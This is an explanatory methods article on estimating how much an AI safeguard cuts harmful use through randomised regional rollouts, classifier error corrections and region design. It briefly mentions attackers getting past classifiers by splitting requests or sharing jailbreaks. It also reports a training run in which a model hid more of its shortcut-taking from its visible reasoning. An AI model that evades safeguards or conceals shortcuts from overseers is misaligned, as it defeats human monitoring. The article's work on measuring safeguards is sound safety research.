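# Measuring whether an AI safeguard reduces harmful use with randomised regional rollouts, and the bias from trimming poorly matched regions

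## What a regional trial of an AI safeguard measures

In a regional trial of an AI safeguard, a company switches on a protective measure in randomly chosen regions and delays it in the others. The safeguard can be anything the company adds to a deployed AI system to reduce harmful use, such as a request filter, a policy of refusing certain tasks or an age check. Harmful use here means the use that the safeguard is meant to prevent. A region can be a country, a province or a metropolitan area, as long as the safeguard is either on or off throughout it. During the trial, analysts count harmful incidents in the treated regions, where the safeguard is on, and in the control regions, where it is still off. They use the difference to estimate how much harmful use the safeguard prevents.

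The method comes from advertising. In 2011, two researchers at Google, Vaver and Koehler, used it in *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments* to measure how many clicks and sales a search advertisement causes. As of December 2026, no company or research group appears to have published a randomised regional trial of an AI safeguard, so the method and its usual practices have to be borrowed from advertising. Analysts sometimes leave out regions that resemble no other region, because the remaining regions match more closely. If a safeguard works better in some places than in others, leaving regions out can change the estimated effect.

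### The evidence on safeguards so far

Developers learn most of what they know about their safeguards from deliberate attacks. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the usual practice. Developers measure how often a classifier, a model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, catches the harmful ones. They have testers, called red teams, try to get round the defences of the whole system, and they pay bounties to outsiders who succeed. After release they track how well detection performs and how attackers' methods develop, but the report does not list randomised field trials among these practices.

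These tests yield figures such as the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that such a figure can mislead unless the developer also tests the model without its safeguards. They reason that a capable model may be dangerous even with a high refusal rate, since some attackers will get past the refusals, while a model that rarely refuses may be harmless if it has no dangerous abilities. They reviewed companies' published reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested both versions.

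*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success (a simplification), that chance would be just under 7%, so the safeguard would stop about 93% of attempts but only about 50% of attackers who try ten times. The share of harmful use it prevents among real users could be near either number, depending on how many people give up after one refusal, how many rephrase and try again, and how many would have done no harm with the answer anyway. Tests with hired attackers can't measure this, because developers pay them to persist.

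Some researchers try to close the gap with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer. A red team first records how much time its members need to get harmful requests answered. Experts then estimate how many people attempt serious misuse in a year, how long they are willing to spend on it, how likely an attempt of a given length is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The model subtracts the time spent evading safeguards from the time people are willing to spend, and calculates the remaining expected damage. Only the red-team times are measured from actual attempts. Most of the other inputs rest on expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".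 A field trial could replace some of that judgement with counts, at least for harms that are common enough to count.

Randomised trials such as human uplift studies already exist in AI safety. An uplift study measures how much AI access adds to a person's ability by giving some participants access to an AI system, withholding it from others, and comparing how well the two groups perform a task. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. A trial of a safeguard would instead compare the same AI system with and without the safeguard. Uplift studies also have to use students and professionals in place of the malicious actors governments worry about, because nobody can recruit those actors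 for a study. A regional trial, by contrast, includes anyone who misuses the product in the treated and control regions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, lists limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses among the key challenges for policymakers. It calls for more research on how robust safeguards are in practice for different communities. The report attributes the lack of evidence partly to how quickly developers release and change models, which makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. A company that launches a safeguard in stages has a few weeks or months in which it can evaluate the safeguard under such conditions.

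### The overall reduction

The effect of a safeguard on a region is the difference between the number of incidents there with the safeguard and the number without it over the same weeks. Let Yᵢ(1) be the number of incidents in region i during the trial if the safeguard is on, and Yᵢ(0) the number if it is off. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes. The safeguard prevents Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1) incidents in region i. Analysts cannot observe this difference directly, because the region either has the safeguard or does not, so they see only one of the two numbers.

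The notation relies on an unstated assumption that a region's count depends only on that region's own safeguard. Spillover, in which the safeguard in one region causes a change in another, violates this assumption. In *Estimating causal effects using geo experiments* (2016), a later account of the method from Google, Kerman, Vaver and Koehler state the advertising version as their key assumption, which is that users in each region contribute to sales only in that region.

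A company that must decide whether a safeguard is worth its costs will mostly want to know the overall reduction. This is the number of incidents that the safeguard would prevent if it were on in every region, divided by the number there would be if it were on in none:

R = Σ [Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1)] / Σ Yᵢ(0)

Suppose an AI service operates in twelve regions, A to L, of very unequal size. Its safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in the two largest regions, where users have had more practice at getting round such measures, and by 30% everywhere else. The table gives both potential outcomes for each region in one month, though a real company could observe only one of them.

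| Region (invented) | Incidents without the safeguard | Cut | Incidents with the safeguard | Incidents prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4,000 | 10% | 3,600 | 400 |
| B | 3,000 | 10% | 2,700 | 300 |
| C | 1,000 | 30% | 700 | 300 |
| D | 980 | 30% | 686 | 294 |
| E | 800 | 30% | 560 | 240 |
| F | 790 | 30% | 553 | 237 |
| G | 510 | 30% | 357 | 153 |
| H | 500 | 30% | 350 | 150 |
| I | 400 | 30% | 280 | 120 |
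| J | 395 | 30% | 276.5 | 118.5 |
| K | 250 | 30% | 175 | 75 |
| L | 245 | 30% | 171.5 | 73.5 |
| Total | 12,870 | | 10,409 | 2,461 |

(The half incidents are averages, as one might get over many such months.)

The overall reduction is 2,461 divided by 12,870, or 19.1%. Averaging the twelve regional reductions, two of 10% and ten of 30%, gives a much higher figure of 26.7%. This simple average gives region L, with 245 incidents, the same weight as region A, with 4,000. Regions A and B together have 54% of the incidents but only a sixth of the weight in the average.

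The overall reduction is also an average of the regional percentage cuts, with each region weighted by its incidents without the safeguard. The overall reduction minus the simple average equals the covariance between a region's incidents without the safeguard and its percentage cut, divided by the mean number of such incidents per region. If the safeguard cuts harmful use by the same proportion everywhere, the covariance is zero and the two figures are equal, however much the regions differ in size. The simple average overstates the overall reduction if the safeguard does worse in large regions, as here, and understates it if the safeguard does worse in small ones.

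Someone who runs the service in a single region, and knows nothing about how that region differs from the rest, might reasonably want the simple average, 26.7%. It is the wrong figure for a company or regulator that cares about the number of people harmed. Applied to the 12,870 incidents, it would mean 3,432 fewer, which is 971 more than the safeguard can prevent. An analyst who left out (trimmed) regions A and B because neither has a close match among the other regions would find a cut of 30% by either method. That figure would be correct for the ten remaining regions but much too high for the service as a whole.

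### Comparing regions at the same time

The simplest way to estimate the overall reduction is to switch the safeguard on everywhere and compare this month's incidents with last month's. But the number of incidents can also change for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. Suppose the invented service is growing. It had 10,296 incidents in the month before the launch, and would have had 12,870 in the month after without the safeguard, but has 10,409 with it. The company sees a rise of about 1% and concludes that the safeguard is useless, although it prevented 2,461 incidents. If abuse was instead already declining, and the month before had 16,000 incidents, the safeguard would appear to have cut harmful use by 35%, even though it prevented the same number of incidents.

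Swings of this size occur in advertising data. In a 100-region example from Kerman and colleagues, weekly sales in the test period were about 27% higher than in the preceding six weeks, for reasons unrelated to the extra advertising. Anyone comparing sales before and after would have attributed the whole rise to the advertisements. Besides growth and season, AI services can be affected by the arrival of a new model or a newly posted way round the old defences. Companies also tend to introduce safeguards at times that distort the comparison. If a company acts because incidents have just spiked, incidents will often fall the next month anyway, and the safeguard will appear to have caused the drop.

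Bluesky, a social network, made a claim of this kind in its transparency report for 2025. In October of that year, it began to detect toxic replies and make them less visible, in some cases by hiding them behind an extra click. Daily reports of anti-social behaviour then fell by about 79%. It would be surprising if changes over time alone explained so large a fall, but without a control group there is no way to tell how much of it the feature caused. People also don't report replies they never see, so reports can fall steeply even if people write as many toxic replies as before.

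Something like that happened on Nextdoor, a social platform for neighbourhoods. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 users, of measures that made offensive content less visible. Neither trial found a significant effect on how much offensive content people created or how often they visited the site. The result does not refute the 79%, because Nextdoor is a different platform from Bluesky and moderation of posts is not a safeguard on an AI system. It does show that a control group can reveal whether a measure changed behaviour, which a falling line on a chart cannot do.

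Control regions account for changes over time, such as growth, news and new models, because these affect both groups at once. But if managers chose which regions got the safeguard first, they might pick those where harm is worst or the local team is keenest, and the two groups would then differ from the start in ways that no one could fully list. Vaver and Koehler recommend assigning regions at random because regions may differ in hidden ways, including in how they respond to the treatment, and randomising balances such differences between the groups on average.

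The twelve invented regions show why that sentence needs the qualifier "statistically speaking". Suppose the company randomly draws six of them to receive the safeguard. The crudest estimate of incidents prevented doubles the control regions' total, to represent the whole service without the safeguard, and subtracts double the treated regions' total, to represent the whole service with it. If the draw happens to treat the six smallest regions, G to L, the control total is 10,570 and the treated total is 1,610, so the estimate is 17,920 incidents prevented, more than the whole service would have had without the safeguard. If the draw treats A to F, the estimate is minus 12,998, which wrongly suggests that the safeguard increased incidents.

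Both estimates are absurd, but their average is exactly 2,461, the true number. Every possible draw has an equally likely counterpart in which the treated and control regions are swapped, and the errors of the two cancel exactly. The estimate is therefore correct when averaged over all 924 possible draws. Bias is the gap between that average and the true number, so here it is zero. The standard deviation measures how far a single estimate typically falls from the average, and with twelve regions this unequal, it is far too large for a single estimate to be useful. A company gets only one draw, so it will want to reduce the standard deviation by matching regions, grouping them or leaving some out, but doing so can reintroduce bias.

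### Why whole regions

Randomising individual users instead of regions would give the trial far more units. With 100,000 users, as in a trial like Nextdoor's, random assignment makes the two halves very similar, whereas a random split of twelve regions can be as uneven as A to F against G to L. A company should randomise users when a safeguard affects only the person who encounters it and each person keeps to one account, but these conditions often fail with misuse.

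When a trial randomises accounts, the same person can end up in both groups. Someone blocked by a filter can open a second account, which may be assigned to the control group, where the filter is off. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can already get past some classifiers by spreading a harmful request over several accounts. Advertising trials that randomise cookies (the small files websites use to recognise a browser) have a milder form of this problem. Kerman and colleagues explain that a person may own several devices, each with its own cookies, and that cookies come and go, so many people in these trials get a mixture of both treatments.

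Users who work out that a trial is running can also exploit it. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) gives two reasons why randomised trials of moderation are difficult. One is that malicious people could use the accounts that escape moderation to post what they like. A regional trial is harder to exploit this way, though not always by much, because users would have to move to another region, or pretend to, rather than open another account. The other reason is ethical, since leaving some users unmoderated leaves up content that may harm others. Randomising by region doesn't remove this objection, but a staged launch weakens it, because the control regions would have had to wait anyway and randomisation decides only the order.

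Users in a trial can also affect one another's results. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a system's safeguards, may pass it on to others who intend harm. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described a similar problem in uplift studies, where participants in the same class or workplace share strategies. In a safeguard trial, a user whom the filter blocks can simply ask a friend in the control group to submit the request. The count of harmful uses then falls in the treated group and rises in the control group, so the safeguard appears to work even though the same harm has been done. Giving whole regions the same treatment reduces this problem because friends, classmates and colleagues mostly end up in the same group, but it doesn't prevent sharing between strangers in online forums.

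Regional trials also suit the way companies launch features, which is often market by market because laws, languages and support staff differ. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased launches an underused opportunity for experiments, and one that requires little extra of a company, since it often cannot give a new technology to everybody at once anyway. Paskov and colleagues were studying what AI access does for users, but the point also applies to safeguards. If a lottery sets the launch order instead of operational convenience, analysts do not have to assume that the order is unrelated to harmful use, and the company gives up little more than its freedom to choose who goes first. Regional trials also help with privacy, because they use totals and nobody has to follow individual users over time. Vaver and Koehler counted this among their advantages, and it may matter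 more when the behaviour being measured is a crime.

Advertisers turned to regional trials for similar reasons. At the time of the 2011 paper, Google already ran trials that randomly assigned each search to show an advertisement or not. These worked well for the search itself, but they could not follow a person who searched several times and bought something days later, perhaps in a shop. Trials that randomised by cookie had trouble with people who used several devices. Vaver and Koehler therefore divided a country into non-overlapping areas, which they called "geos". For the United States, they suggested the 210 market areas defined by the ratings company Nielsen. Analysts randomly assign each area to treatment or control. During a baseline period, both groups are treated the same. The advertiser then changes its spending in the treated areas only, and analysts compare how sales or clicks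 change in the two groups, using each area's baseline figure to correct for its size.

A regional trial of search advertising shows why the method is worth the effort. An advertiser showed its search advertisements in half of the areas for several weeks. Dividing its spending by the number of paid clicks gave a cost of $2.40 per click. The trial put the cost of each additional click at $3, because about a fifth of the paid clicks had replaced clicks on ordinary search results, which would have been free. Counting the requests a safeguard blocks has the same problem. Some blocked users rephrase and succeed a minute later, and others were never going to do any harm, so the number of blocks can be far from the number of incidents prevented.

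An advertiser can vary how much it spends, so it divides the extra sales by the extra spending. A safeguard that is either on or off has no comparable dose, so the company reports the overall reduction in harmful use instead. Two conditions that Vaver and Koehler set for the regions apply almost unchanged. The company must be able to deliver the treatment region by region with reasonable accuracy, even though people travel, and it must be able to record the outcome region by region. The second condition is easy for a shop to meet because it has sales records. A company with a safeguard has no equivalent record of harm, so it has to compile the count from classifiers, user reports and human reviewers, all of which are sometimes wrong.

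## Counting harmful use in each region

Before choosing a data source, the company has to decide what counts as an incident. Analysts should count harmful conversations, meaning those in which the AI system gave the help that the safeguard is meant to prevent. A request for help with a scam does little harm if the system refuses it. If analysts count requests instead, a filter that stops every one of them will seem to have no effect, and may even seem to make things worse, because people often try again after a refusal.

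Evaluators also need the number of harmful conversations, because the rate per million can mislead when a safeguard changes how much people use the service. Suppose 200 of a region's million conversations are harmful, and the safeguard annoys legitimate users enough that they have 100,000 fewer harmless conversations. The rate rises from 200 to 222 per million, although the number of harmful conversations is the same.

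### Four possible counts

Classifier flags are the only count that covers every conversation in every region at low cost, but they miss harmful requests that look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past some classifiers by splitting a malicious request into innocent-looking steps. Classifiers built for similar purposes can also flag largely different messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) compares two detectors on 1.5 million user messages, one a list of words and phrases and the other a moderation classifier for harassment. Their agreement score was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Together they flagged 3.00% of messages, but adjusting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.90%. The adjusted estimate still leaves out whatever both detectors missed.

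Banned accounts are easy to count, but each ban is the company's response to a user who may have caused one incident or hundreds. The safeguard can lower the number of bans by stopping users before they do anything serious, or raise it if the company bans people for repeatedly triggering the new filter. A ban also prevents further incidents on that account, so it is partly a safeguard itself. Anthropic's classifiers both detect violations and enforce its policy in real time, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

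User reports measure harmful use better on social networks than on chatbots. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, notes that people mostly use AI in private, which limits what third parties can report. Someone who wanted instructions for a fraud and got them has no reason to complain. Reports are more useful when the user is the victim, as with bad advice about self-harm, but a safeguard that displays a warning with a "report" button will still raise the count by making reporting easier.

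Harm recorded outside the product, by police, hospitals or hotlines, is closest to what the public cares about, and a safeguard can't easily change how those bodies count. The difficulty is tracing the harm to one product. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* cites more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse content that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, detected in the first half of 2025. That total does not say whose AI system made the material or where the user was. The effect of a single safeguard will also usually be too small to see in such data. If a product contributes to 5% of the fraud in a region and its safeguard prevents a fifth of that, recorded fraud falls by 1%. (Users who move to another product may make up even that.)

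For most harms, this leaves classifier flags as the main count, as long as people check them. The other counts are more useful for detecting problems with the flags.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the clearest denominators. The company estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicide, the figures were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. The user figure covered only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also included implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so neither can be converted into the other. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers.

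These are rates of distress among users, and most of those conversations involve no misuse. The closest measure to an outcome is how often the model responded badly. OpenAI estimated that this rate fell by 65% for self-harm and suicide after an update and some new safeguards. It did not publish the rate before or after, so outsiders cannot tell how many bad responses the 65% represents. Like Bluesky's, the comparison had no control group. OpenAI also used the same written guidelines to train the model and to define a bad response, so it is hard to tell whether the model behaved better or only fit the guidelines better.

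Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans each half-year, but not how many accounts it has. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025, 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The eightfold rise between the last two periods could reflect more users, more abuse, better detection or a stricter policy. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 3% to about 11%, which suggests that the mix of banned accounts had changed. Some bans have little to do with harm, since Anthropic's more recent pages list breaches of its rules on supported countries among the grounds for action.

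Reports of child sexual abuse material show how a new detector affects a count. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic relied on hash matching, which compares uploaded images with a database of known material, and sent 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. A year later it also had a classifier for material not in the database, which accounted for 2,018 reports. Hash matching accounted for another 12,614, so the new detector explains only part of the rise.

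OpenAI's reports to the same clearinghouse rose from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Again, there is no figure for total use, and OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one piece of content.

Other published figures come from tests rather than real use. Before releasing a model, xAI requires that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test questions about biology and chemistry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search for the yearly number of US conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The search found no public source with complete data. A company that runs a regional trial will have to build its own count, with no published benchmark to check it against.

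### How classifier errors change the apparent reduction

A classifier makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If a share h of all conversations is harmful, the classifier correctly flags s × h of the total and wrongly flags f × (1 − h). The observed rate of flags, p, is the sum of the two:

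p = s·h + f·(1 − h)

Suppose 200 conversations per million are harmful, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Per million conversations, it flags 160 harmful ones and about 100 harmless ones, or about 260 in all. The table shows how the flags in treated regions change under different assumptions.

| Invented case, per million conversations | Harmful | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags | All flags | Apparent cut |
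|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguard off | 200 | 80% | 160 | 100 | 260 | |
| Real cut of 30% | 140 | 80% | 112 | 100 | 212 | 18.5% |
| No real cut, users reword requests | 200 | 60% | 120 | 100 | 220 | 15.4% |
| Real cut of 30%, users reword requests | 140 | 60% | 84 | 100 | 184 | 29.2% |

In the second row, the safeguard prevents 30% of harmful conversations, but flags fall by only 18.5% because the 100 false flags remain. If the error rates are the same with and without the safeguard, the percentage fall in flags is very nearly the percentage fall in harmful conversations multiplied by the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Here the precision without the safeguard is 160 out of 260, or 61.5%, and 61.5% of 30% is 18.5%. Missed conversations do not distort the percentage as long as the classifier misses the same share everywhere. With no false flags,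 flags would fall by the full 30% whether the classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations or 20%.

Applied to messages, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about as many mistaken flags as OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI makes the same point with a medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

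The third row is more worrying because the safeguard only teaches users to word their requests less openly. The classifier then catches 60% of harmful conversations instead of 80%, and the company sees an apparent reduction of 15.4%, close to the 18.5% it would see if the safeguard really worked. In the last row, the safeguard both reduces harmful use and changes how users word their requests. The apparent cut of 29.2% is almost right, but only because two errors cancel. Sensitivity can also rise, for example if the safeguard inserts warnings that make harmful conversations easier to spot. If it rises to 90%, a real cut of 30% looks like 13.1%.

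Something similar happened in a small training run described in the October 2026 safety report on Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run penalised visible signs of shortcut-taking in the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### A classifier that is separate and frozen

The company should not measure a safeguard with the same classifier that triggers it. Suppose a filter blocks every conversation that a classifier flags, and analysts then run that classifier over the conversations that got through. They will find no flags, so the safeguard will appear to have cut harmful use by 100%. In the example above, the classifier misses 40 harmful conversations per million, so the real cut is at most 80%, and less if blocked users rephrase and succeed. A second classifier trained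 on the same examples will probably miss many of the same conversations, and so also overstate the cut, though by less. It is better to train the measuring classifier on different data and not use it to block or ban anyone.

Analysts should also freeze this classifier, using the same version, instructions and threshold in all regions from the start of the baseline period to the end of the trial. Companies normally update their detectors whenever they learn of a new trick. If an update reaches the treated regions first, perhaps because the safety team is paying more attention to them, it will change the flags there, and that change will look like an effect of the safeguard. Updates that reach all regions on the same day do less damage, but they still make the trial period hard to compare with the baseline. A company that needs a better detector for its daily work can run it alongside the frozen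 one.

A frozen classifier gradually misses more harmful use as users invent new methods. If they invent them equally fast everywhere, the percentage becomes only slightly less precise. But people in treated regions have more reason to reword their requests, and freezing the classifier does nothing about that. People have to read conversations to find out whether the classifier's sensitivity has fallen by different amounts in the treated and control regions.

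### Human labels from both arms

Reviewers should read random samples from treated and control regions in one mixed queue, without knowing which region a conversation comes from or whether the classifier flagged it. Otherwise, a reviewer who expects the safeguard to work may judge borderline cases in the treated regions more leniently. Full blinding is difficult when the safeguard leaves a standard refusal or warning in the text, so analysts should mask these messages where this wouldn't hide the outcome.

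*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an evaluation of a mental health AI in which clinicians reviewed 600 real conversations, picked at random regardless of what the automated systems had flagged, to put an upper limit on the failures those systems missed. If reviewers find no failures in a sample of n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 600 conversations this is 0.5%, or 5,000 per million, which is 25 times the rate of harmful conversations in the example above. A random sample of a few hundred conversations is enough for common problems but gives almost no information about rare ones.

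Protecting users' privacy makes the samples less random. In that evaluation, the data came only from people who had agreed to share their conversations for research, and people who misuse a product seem unlikely to volunteer. *Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (2025) addresses a similar problem in medical trials in which the accurately measured outcomes are an unrepresentative subset. Corrections need assumptions about who is missing, and in a trial of a safeguard the missing people are the ones of most interest. A company will do better to set up a secure review process that can draw on all conversations, if its terms and the law allow this.

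Experts also disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge model responses about mental health, the clinicians agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time. If reviewers make the same mistakes in both arms, their errors make the measured reduction in harmful use smaller, much as the classifier's errors do in the second row of the table. Having two people read each conversation, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces the problem but at least doubles the cost.

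### Correcting the count

If analysts know the two error rates, they can solve the formula above for the true rate:

h = (p − f) / (s − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with a confidence interval, for tests in which one AI model grades another. In the example, it corrects the count from 260 flags to 200 harmful conversations. It works only if the error rates are right. Many applications assume that these rates are the same in both arms of a trial, and *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) states this assumption explicitly for medical records.

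A safeguard that changes how users write violates this assumption, and the correction then increases the error. In the third row of the table, users reword their requests and nothing else changes. If analysts measure a sensitivity of 80% in the control regions and use it for the treated regions too, they estimate 150 harmful conversations from 220 flags, and the false reduction grows from 15.4% to 25%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two AI models. In simulations, sharing one set of error rates between the models could give a worse answer than no correction at all, and on one real test it confidently ranked the weaker model above the stronger one. Each arm of a safeguard trial therefore needs its own human labels. Labels from before the trial don't solve the problem either, because every method of carrying a correction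 over to new data assumes that something about the classifier has stayed the same (*Calibrate-Extrapolate*, 2024).

Prediction-powered inference corrects the classifier's count without estimating its error rates. Analysts take the share of all conversations that the classifier flagged and subtract its average error in a random sample that people have labelled. If it flagged 260 per million overall, and in the labelled sample it flagged 60 per million more than were harmful, the estimate is 200 per million. In the examples in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), confidence intervals calculated as if the machine labels were correct missed the true value every time. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the method is unbiased and, in large samples, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. A refined version, PPI++, gives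 the classifier less weight when its labels are less informative.

With rare harms, even the refined version needs a great many labels. Suppose people label 100,000 randomly chosen conversations in the control regions of the example, where the true rate is 200 per million, and the classifier covers many millions more. The formulas from Chen and colleagues give the following standard deviations, per million conversations:

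| Method (invented case) | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 45 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 45 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 37 |
| PPI++ | 32 |

A 30% cut would lower the rate by 60 per million. With 100,000 labels in each arm and PPI++, labelling alone would give the estimated difference between the arms a standard deviation of about 43 per million, and the ordinary noise from rare incidents would add to that. The estimate would be too imprecise to justify paying for 200,000 expert labels.

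Reviewers can label a larger share of the conversations that are likely to be harmful. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced for social science, allows this as long as analysts set and record each conversation's chance of being labelled. A conversation that nobody labels keeps its machine label. For a labelled one, analysts subtract the machine label from the human label, divide the result by the chance of labelling, and add that to the machine label. If a conversation had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled, an error in its machine label counts ten times, to account for errors in conversations that reviewers didn't see.

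Suppose reviewers read all 260 flagged conversations in the example and confirm that 160 are harmful. The classifier missed another 40 harmful conversations, 30 of which are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reviewers read a random tenth of these 10,000 and find three harmful ones, which count as 30. They also read a random 2,000 of the remaining 989,740, which contain the other ten harmful conversations. About 98% of the time they will find none of the ten and estimate a total of 190. In most of the other cases they will find one, which counts as 495, and estimate 685. With only 3,260 labels, the estimate is correct on average and usually close to the true total of 200, but about 2% of the time it is more than three times that total.

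This weakness matters more in a safeguard trial than in most social science, because users who learn to disguise their requests move into that low-scoring group, where labels are fewest. Labelling more conversations from accounts that the classifier flagged in the baseline period would partly address this. The safeguard was off everywhere then, so it cannot have affected which accounts were flagged, and these users are the most likely to try to evade it. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct; *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses the case where they are not.

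### Classifiers in different languages

Regions often differ in language, and classifiers work better in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, warns that a classifier can score well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never tested it there. It reports missed harm and false alarms separately, on a test set covering 17 languages. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares classifiers by the share of unsafe content they catch and by their false-positive rates. Analysts of a regional trial need both figures for each language, since a single accuracy score cannot go into the formula.

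A safeguard that reduces harmful use equally everywhere can appear to have unequal effects if an analyst looks only at flags, because the classifier's false-positive rate can differ between languages. Suppose the safeguard cuts harmful use by 30% everywhere, and the classifier has the error rates of the example in one language but three times the false-positive rate in another. In the first language, flags fall from 260 to 212 per million, or 18.5%. In the second, they fall from 460 to 412 per million, or 10.4%.

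Uneven sensitivity also changes how much each region counts towards the overall reduction. In the twelve invented regions, the safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in A and B and by 30% elsewhere, for an overall reduction of 19.1%. Suppose the classifier has no false positives but catches half as large a share of incidents in the language of A and B as in the other languages. The measured reduction in each region is still correct. But the classifier halves the incident counts in A and B relative to those in the other regions, so their smaller reductions get too little weight and the overall reduction comes out at 22.5%. Pairing regions that share a language would not remove this error, because the weights would still be wrong. To correct it, analysts need enough human labels in each language to estimate how many incidents the classifier misses.

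## Drawing region boundaries when harmful use can move

A region needs a border that few users cross, as well as the two conditions given earlier, accurate delivery and a separate count of incidents. Small areas usually don't have such a border. Vaver and Koehler advise against regions as small as postal codes, because people travel and advertising platforms locate them imperfectly. A commuter who lives in a treated postal code and works in a control one would have the safeguard at home but not at work.

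AI services can infer a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This usually gives the right country and less often the right town, but it gives the wrong place for anyone using a virtual private network (VPN) with a server somewhere else. If the company uses the same address to apply the safeguard and to count incidents, both records place the user in the same wrong region, so the error doesn't show in the data.

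### How advertisers draw regions

The US market areas mentioned earlier follow television audiences. Google also builds its own areas from postal codes. According to Google's *Conversion Lift based on geography experiment Pitch Template*, the borders of these areas run through the least populated places possible and do not cut across well-known commutes.

*Randomized Experimental Design via Geographic Clustering* (Rolnick, Aydin and colleagues, 2016) replaced this manual work with data on where people search. Its algorithm, GeoCUTS, starts from 1% of Google searches over 28 days and lays a grid over the country, with about 11,000 cells for the United States. It links two cells if the same browsers search from both. Each browser adds √(*ab*) to the strength of the link, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of searches it made in the two cells. The algorithm drops links between distant cells,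 then divides the grid into regions of similar weight while cutting as few strong links as it can. It put San Francisco, Berkeley and Palo Alto in one region and left Sacramento out.

To compare sets of regions, Rolnick and colleagues defined a quality score. Take a random search from a region and ask what share of that person's searches come from the same region. The average answer is the region's quality:

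Qₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ² / (Aₖ × Sᵢ)

Here aᵢₖ is the number of searches person i makes in region k, Aₖ is the total made there by everyone, and Sᵢ is the total person i makes anywhere. The whole map's score, Q, is the mean over regions, and it equals 1 if nobody crosses a border.

Q also measures how much travel weakens a trial. Rolnick and colleagues showed that if each person responds in proportion to the share of their searches made in treated regions, the estimate averages Q times the true effect. For the US market areas, Q was 0.88 among people who searched on more than ten of the 28 days and 0.80 among people who searched from at least two grid cells. A true cut of 30% would therefore be estimated, on average, as 26.4% in the first group and 24% in the second. GeoCUTS scored almost the same (0.87 and 0.79), and it can be run for countries that have no market areas. These figures describe ordinary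 searchers, though, and people who misuse an AI system may travel more or less.

Less use leaks across boundaries when regions are larger. When Rolnick and colleagues divided France into about 50 regions, 42% of the mobile group's searches came from regions with a quality of at least 0.8. With about 25 regions, the share was 56%. But the trial then has half as many units. Merging the twelve invented regions into six would leave 20 possible draws instead of 924, and one unlucky draw would matter more.

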